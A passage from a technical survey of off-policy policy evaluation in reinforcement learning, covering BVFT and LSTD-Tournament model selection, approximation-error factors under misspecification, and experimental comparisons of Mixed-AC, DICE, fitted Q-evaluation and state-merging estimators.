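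LSTDQ's linear system is singular when the two value functions are used as features. Both processes produce the same averages of features, next features and rewards, so they have the same matrix $A$ and vector $b$. The correct coefficients are $(1,0)$ in one process and $(0,1)$ in the other. Both must solve $A\theta=b$, which is possible only if $A$ is singular. An analyst can check the estimated matrix for this problem, but there is no comparable check for completeness or ratio realizability.

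### Comparing candidates in pairs

The last row of the table belongs to an estimator that needs only a realizable class, at the price of stronger coverage. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, call it BVFT, for batch value-function tournament. They developed it for learning optimal policies and note that it adapts to evaluation. For candidates $f$ and $f'$ it works as follows:

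1. Round the values of both functions to a grid.
2. Group all state-action pairs on which the rounded $f$ agrees and the rounded $f'$ agrees.
3. Regress the targets $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ on group membership, which means averaging them within each group.
4. Record the root mean squared difference between $f$ and these averages.

The score of $f$ is the largest difference over all opponents $f'$, and the candidate with the smallest score wins.

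When one of the two candidates is $Q^\pi$, the grouping can represent it up to rounding. Regression on the groups is the Bellman operator of a pooled process, so it contracts the largest difference between functions and has $Q^\pi$ as its only fixed point. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but they do no harm because every wrong candidate is also compared with $Q^\pi$, which scores close to zero in all of its comparisons.

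The corrected squared loss failed on the class $\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+1\}$ in the three-state example. BVFT groups $(x,b)$ with $v$, because each function assigns them the same value, and keeps $(x,a)$ and $u$ separate. The regression turns $Q^\pi+1$ into $Q^\pi+\tfrac12$, so the wrong candidate scores 1/2 and the right one scores 0.

To control the errors in every possible pooled process, Xie and Jiang assume that $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is at most $C_S$ times the share of $s'$ in the data, for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and that the starting distribution satisfies the same bound. They also assume that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least $1/C_A$. Pooling averages transition probabilities, so it preserves the first condition. In the running example, $C_S=3$ and $C_A=2$, so their product is 6, while the largest occupancy ratio is 8/3. The first condition restricts the process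 as well as the log. If transitions are deterministic and can end in any of a million states, $C_S$ is at least a million. But if every next state comes from a mixture of $d$ fixed distributions, some data distribution achieves $C_S\le d$.

BVFT's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, because a finer grid means more groups to estimate. Jia and colleagues show that aggregated coverage can replace the stronger condition. For evaluation over $H$ steps, an adapted version needs on the order of

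$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\log(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4}$$

records, where $\bar C$ is now the largest aggregated coverage over the groupings from all pairs of candidates. Together with their lower bound, this settles the role of $\bar C$, though not the dependence on $\epsilon$, which is $1/\epsilon$ in one bound and $1/\epsilon^4$ in the other.

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) keeps the tournament but replaces the grouping with LSTDQ, using the two candidates as features. In this LSTD-Tournament, the score of $f$ against $f'$ is the larger of two averages in absolute value, namely $f$'s residuals weighted by $f$ and by $f'$. Over all opponents, the worst score of $f$ is therefore

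$$\max_{g\in F}\Big|\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[g(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

This is the objective of minimax Q-function learning with the candidates themselves as weights.

It works without the occupancy ratio because of the linear structure within each pair. With $Q^\pi$ and $f$ as features, the two candidates have coefficients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With unlimited data, the two averages for $f$ form a vector equal to $A$ times the difference of these coefficient vectors. Its length is at least $\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\min}(A)$, where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of the two-by-two matrix $A$. The coverage condition requires $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ to stay away from zero for every rival $f$ of $Q^\pi$. Because the method uses no grid, the sampling error of the scores is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

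However, errors can nearly cancel in these averages. The bad candidate from the first section, whose value is 1 instead of 1/2, scores 0.29 against $Q^\pi$ in BVFT but only 1/32 in LSTD-Tournament. Distinguishing 1/32 from zero takes a couple of hundred records. The matrix is also nearly singular when $f$ is close to $Q^\pi$, so the guarantee is weakest where a wrong choice would matter least. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses this with a bound that allows singular matrices and compares the selected function with the best candidate, even if no candidate is exactly right.

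### A class that is only nearly right

In practice no class contains $Q^\pi$ exactly. If the closest function is within $\epsilon_F$ of it everywhere, the analysis of Xie and Jiang bounds BVFT's error, with unlimited data and a fine grid, by

$$\frac{2+4\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_F,\qquad C=C_SC_A.$$

Some amplification of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose there are a very large number of states, each with a single action. Half have reward 0.6 and half have reward 0.4. The logged states and the starting state are drawn uniformly from all the states, and $\gamma=0.9$. In process A, every state leads to a random state with reward 0.6, and in process B, every state leads to a random state with reward 0.4. In process A, the states with reward 0.6 have value 6 and those with reward 0.4 have value 5.8, for an average of 5.9. In process B, the corresponding values are 4.2 and 4, for an average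 of 4.1.

The class of constant functions is within 0.1 of the truth in both cases. But as long as no state appears twice, either log contains rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and nothing else is known about the next states. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.9 in one of the two processes, which is nine times the approximation error. Poor coverage doesn't explain this, since $C$ is only 2. BVFT's bound gives a factor of about 77 for this case, so it is pessimistic, but no estimator can achieve a factor near 1.

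In general the example gives a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023), Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári determined the best possible factors for linear classes, up to constants. These factors depend on how one measures the error, whether the log covers the whole state space, and whether different states can have the same features, as all states do in this example.

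## Experiments that compare the estimators

Most of the bounds in the preceding sections shrink at the same rate, $n^{-1/2}$, and their constants are too large to predict the error. Experiments can show which estimator does best on a particular log, but an estimator can do badly for two reasons. Its function classes or data may violate the assumptions, or training may fail to find the solution to its objective. Comparisons that use neural networks usually don't separate these two causes.

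### A mixture of one-step and two-step Bellman errors

Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, compared a new estimator, Mixed-AC, with five existing ones on six tasks. Mixed-AC learns a state-value function $V$. Let $T$ here also average over the target policy's action in the current state, so that the true state values satisfy $V=TV$. They then satisfy $V=T(TV)$ as well, and the method works with

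$$(1-\alpha)(V-TV)+\alpha\,(V-T^2V),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The two-step part makes some errors easier to detect. If $V$ is too high by $c$ everywhere, the one-step error is $(1-\gamma)c$ and the two-step error is $(1-\gamma^2)c$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these are $0.1c$ and $0.19c$. But estimating the two-step error takes two consecutive transitions and a product of two action ratios:

$$V(s)-\rho_0r-\rho_0\rho_1\big(\gamma r'+\gamma^2V(s'')\big),$$

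where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the target policy's probabilities of the two logged actions divided by the behaviour policy's. This brings back some of the variance of trajectory weights.

As in minimax Q-function learning, a critic multiplies these residuals by weights. The weights are linear in features of the current state and in predictions of the same features one and two steps later. A neural network learns the predictions from a separate part of the log and then stays fixed. Writing $z(s)$ for the combined features, $\delta_i$ for the mixed residual of record $i$ and $\theta$ for the coefficients of $V$, the method minimises

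$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i z(s_i)\,\delta_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

Since $V$ is linear in $\theta$, this objective is a convex quadratic, and minimizing it doesn't require solving a saddle-point problem. The accompanying theorem bounds the objective but not the error in the value.

### Results on six tasks

The first task is a simulated process with five state variables and two actions. The second hides part of the state, so it falls outside the fully observable setting. The other four are robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with 39 state variables and four continuous action variables. Each log held 2,030 records in the simulated tasks and 5,015 in the robot tasks. The discount factor was 0.9, and Biswas and colleagues repeated everything 100 times. BestDICE is a member of the regularised Lagrangian family that includes the reward and penalises the weights. The mean squared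 errors in $J(\pi)$ were:

| Task | Mixed-AC | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.047 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.0009 | 0.126 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 |
| Open a door | 0.115 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Open a drawer | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Press a button | 0.0035 | 0.0122 | 0.0086 | 0.0153 |
| Open a faucet | 0.159 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

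Mixed-AC was compared with the other value-based methods by the mean squared error of $V$ over a fixed set of test states. It had the lowest error on five tasks, though its lead over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks is within the noise. The figures for Mixed-AC are for $\alpha=0$, and the last column shows minimax Q-function learning with a kernel critic.

| Task | Mixed-AC | Fitted Q-evaluation | Kernel critic |
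|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.144 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.0185 | 0.0222 | 0.0338 |
| Open a door | 0.084 | 0.695 | 1.221 |
| Open a drawer | 0.059 | 0.089 | 2.630 |
| Press a button | 0.0034 | 0.0111 | 0.139 |
| Open a faucet | 0.144 | 1.957 | 8.177 |

These gaps are large, but I wouldn't read them as a ranking of the methods. The settings for Mixed-AC came from a grid of 2,520 combinations, scored by the true error on five pilot logs. Fitted Q-evaluation had 24 combinations and the kernel method nine, while the DICE methods ran with one reported setting each. Fitted Q-evaluation also learned from only about half of each log, because Mixed-AC needed the other half for its critic and the two shared the same split. (The DICE methods used the whole log.)

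The two-step residual itself contributed little. On the faucet task, $\alpha=0.25$ reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.119. On the door task, the best mixture reduced the error by only 2%, because the variance rose by almost as much as the squared bias fell. In the fully observed simulation, using only the two-step residual raised the error from 0.144 to 0.833.

The critic mattered more. With $\alpha=0$, adding the predicted features reduced the error by 24% on the drawer task, 83% on the button task and 85% on the faucet task, but had almost no effect on the door task. The 85% reduction implies an error of about 0.97 on the faucet task without the predicted features, which is still half that of fitted Q-evaluation, so part of the advantage comes from the value class and its tuning. With $\alpha=1$, the predicted features increased the error on all four robot tasks.

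On the door task, the method fitted $V$ to 2,478 records, but the products of two action ratios had an effective sample size of about 151. Biswas and colleagues divided the ratios by their average. In a smaller test without this step, the squared error on the door task was 204 instead of 0.24.

### Experiments with known function classes

In their paper on fitted ratios, van der Laan and Kallus constructed two examples in which the value class contains $Q^\pi$ and the ratio class contains the true ratio, but neither class is complete. Differences between methods then reflect the assumptions more than neural network training.

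The first example adapts a seven-state counterexample by Baird. Its single feature is 0.1 in six states and 1 in the seventh. The seventh state makes up 5% of the data but 79% of the target policy's discounted time. At $\gamma=0.95$, each round of fitted Q-evaluation multiplies the error in the coefficient by 2.10, so after 20 rounds it is about three million times larger. Weighting the regression by the occupancy ratio reduces the factor to 0.80. Both factors are for unlimited data and exact minimisation, so better optimisation can't help the unweighted method.

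The second example has one continuous state variable, one continuous action and Gaussian noise. The value methods share one three-parameter class and the ratio methods share another. With 10,000 records and 300 repetitions, the root mean squared errors in $J(\pi)$, whose true value is 1.30, were:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, weighted by the fitted ratio | 0.052 |
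| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | 0.543 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, unweighted | 41,800 |

The min-max methods had favourable conditions here because van der Laan and Kallus set the critics' parameters beforehand, using a separate calculation on the data distribution. They still deserve credit for reporting a result in which an older method beats both of theirs.

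The ratio methods likely did so much worse than the two best value methods because reweighted rewards are noisy even with the exact ratio, and the final division by $1-\gamma$ magnifies the noise. In a second set of runs, with 5,000 records and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.999, the errors of the ratio methods grew roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Minimax Q-function learning and weighted fitted Q-evaluation were less sensitive to the discount factor. Coverage doesn't explain the gap, because the true ratio's second moment is only about 2.7, even though the ratio is unbounded in this example.

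Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation recovered the ratio most accurately at every sample size, but minimax weight learning estimated the policy's value more accurately. A less accurate ratio can give a better value estimate because the error in $J(\pi)$ depends only on how much the weights violate the balance condition at $Q^\pi$.

A third experiment removed the target policy's action from the log in some of the eight contexts. With 10,000 records, the coverage-stopped method had a median absolute ratio error of 0.032, compared with 1.154 for the standard version and 0.626 for the standard version with ratios capped at 20. The comparison favours the coverage-stopped method because the benchmark was the occupancy up to the first uncovered pair, which only that method is designed to estimate. When the log covered everything, the coverage-stopped and standard versions had similar errors (0.054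 and 0.050).

In their paper on weighted regression, van der Laan and Kallus ran a more realistic test, simulating a cart balancing a pole, with 25,000 records per log and a discount factor of 0.98. Learned occupancy weights reduced the mean absolute error of fitted Q-evaluation from 6.00 to 5.15, on a scale where the largest possible value is 150, and gave the better estimate on 44 of 50 logs. Both versions used linear features, and the unweighted one was essentially LSTDQ with a small penalty. Both also solved for the fixed point directly, so divergence can't explain the difference. The likely explanation is that the features can't represent $Q^\pi$ exactly and the weights shift the approximation error away from the states the target policy visits.

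### High-dimensional states and merging

In *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, Pavse and Hanna (2023) say that DICE methods have potential, citing a benchmark that Voloshin and colleagues began in 2019. They also cite the 2021 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, in which these methods struggled with high-dimensional states and BestDICE did much better than other ratio methods. They found the same about BestDICE in their own preliminary experiments.

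Later work only partly confirms this. In the comparison by Biswas and colleagues, BestDICE beat DualDICE on five of six tasks, but GenDICE beat BestDICE on five of six. Van der Laan and Kallus describe fitted Q-evaluation as still widely used because it is simple. In the newer experiments, its results range from very accurate to divergent.

High dimensions are a problem for ratios because two policies rarely put a robot's limbs in the same configuration, even if they move it along the same path. Pavse and Hanna therefore merge states before estimating the ratio. For a group of states $g$ and an action $a$, the merged ratio is

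$$\frac{d^\pi(g,a)}{d^D(g,a)}=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,\big|\,s\in g,\,a\big],$$

an average of the original ratios, so its variance can't be larger than theirs. Suppose the behaviour policy goes to the first of two equivalent states 99% of the time, and the target policy goes to the second 99% of the time. The original ratios are about 0.01 and 99, with a second moment of 98. The merged ratio is 1.

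The true merged ratio gives the right value only if merged states have the same rewards. Estimating that ratio from the log without bias also requires that merged states lead to each group with the same probabilities and that the target policy act identically in them. Otherwise the method evaluates a pooled process instead of the real one.

Pavse and Hanna combined merging with BestDICE on four simulated robot tasks, which cut the number of state variables from 11–29 to 2–6. Only the condition on rewards held. They divided the squared error of each estimate by the squared error of using the average logged reward, and ran 15 trials for each log size. Merging reduced the error on all four tasks, but they chose each method's settings by its true error. Merging also helped in a small process where they knew both ratios, so part of its benefit is statistical. On an ant-robot maze with only five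 logged trajectories, it also made the error less sensitive to the learning rates, which is a benefit to optimisation.

### Training against a critic

Min-max objectives can be hard to optimise even when the statistical assumptions hold. In the three-state example, let the candidates be $\theta Q^\pi$ and let the weights be a constant $\beta$. The average reward in the log is 1/4, so the objective is

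$$L=\tfrac14\,\beta\,(\theta-1),$$

and its saddle point is at $\theta=1$, $\beta=0$. Suppose we take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.4, downhill in $\theta$ and uphill in $\beta$. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the parameters spiral outwards and after 1,000 steps are about 145 times as far away as at the start. There is no noise here, the classes are adequate, and solving the equation directly gives $\theta=1$ at once. Subtracting the penalty $\tfrac12\beta^2$ fixes the problem, and the distance then eventually shrinks by about 2.7% per step.

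A neural network critic is never fully trained, so a low training loss can mean either that the candidate is accurate or that the critic is too weak to detect its errors. The large effect of the predicted features in Mixed-AC shows that the choice of critic can matter a lot even when a formula gives the inner maximum.

Another problem is that the estimated ratio can be negative. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues, DualDICE's network had no constraint to prevent this and sometimes produced negative ratios, most often on the door task. Their GenDICE and BestDICE networks squared the output to keep it from being negative, but squaring can leave GenDICE stuck at a wrong solution.

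### Choosing settings without the true value

An analyst with a real log can't use the true error to tune $\alpha$, so Biswas and colleagues tested ways to select it from five values using only the log. Their first rule fits $V$ for each $\alpha$ and computes the critic's objective on held-out trajectories. This rule selected the best value in 39% to 65% of runs, depending on the task. On the faucet task, the selected estimates had a mean squared error of 0.222, compared with 0.116 if the best $\alpha$ had always been selected.

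The second rule scores every candidate on the same one-step and two-step residuals, scaled by their sampling noise, whereas the first uses a different mixture of residuals for each candidate. The second rule did worse, selecting the best $\alpha$ in 3% to 39% of runs. In the fully observed simulation, its ranking was close to the reverse of the true one, with a rank correlation of −0.74. The selected estimates had an error of 0.819, compared with 0.148 for always using $\alpha=0$.

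The LSTD-Tournament from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* is designed for this kind of choice, but Biswas and colleagues did not include it. Estimates that differ only in $\alpha$ would be hard for it to choose between, because its guarantee weakens when two candidates are almost the same.
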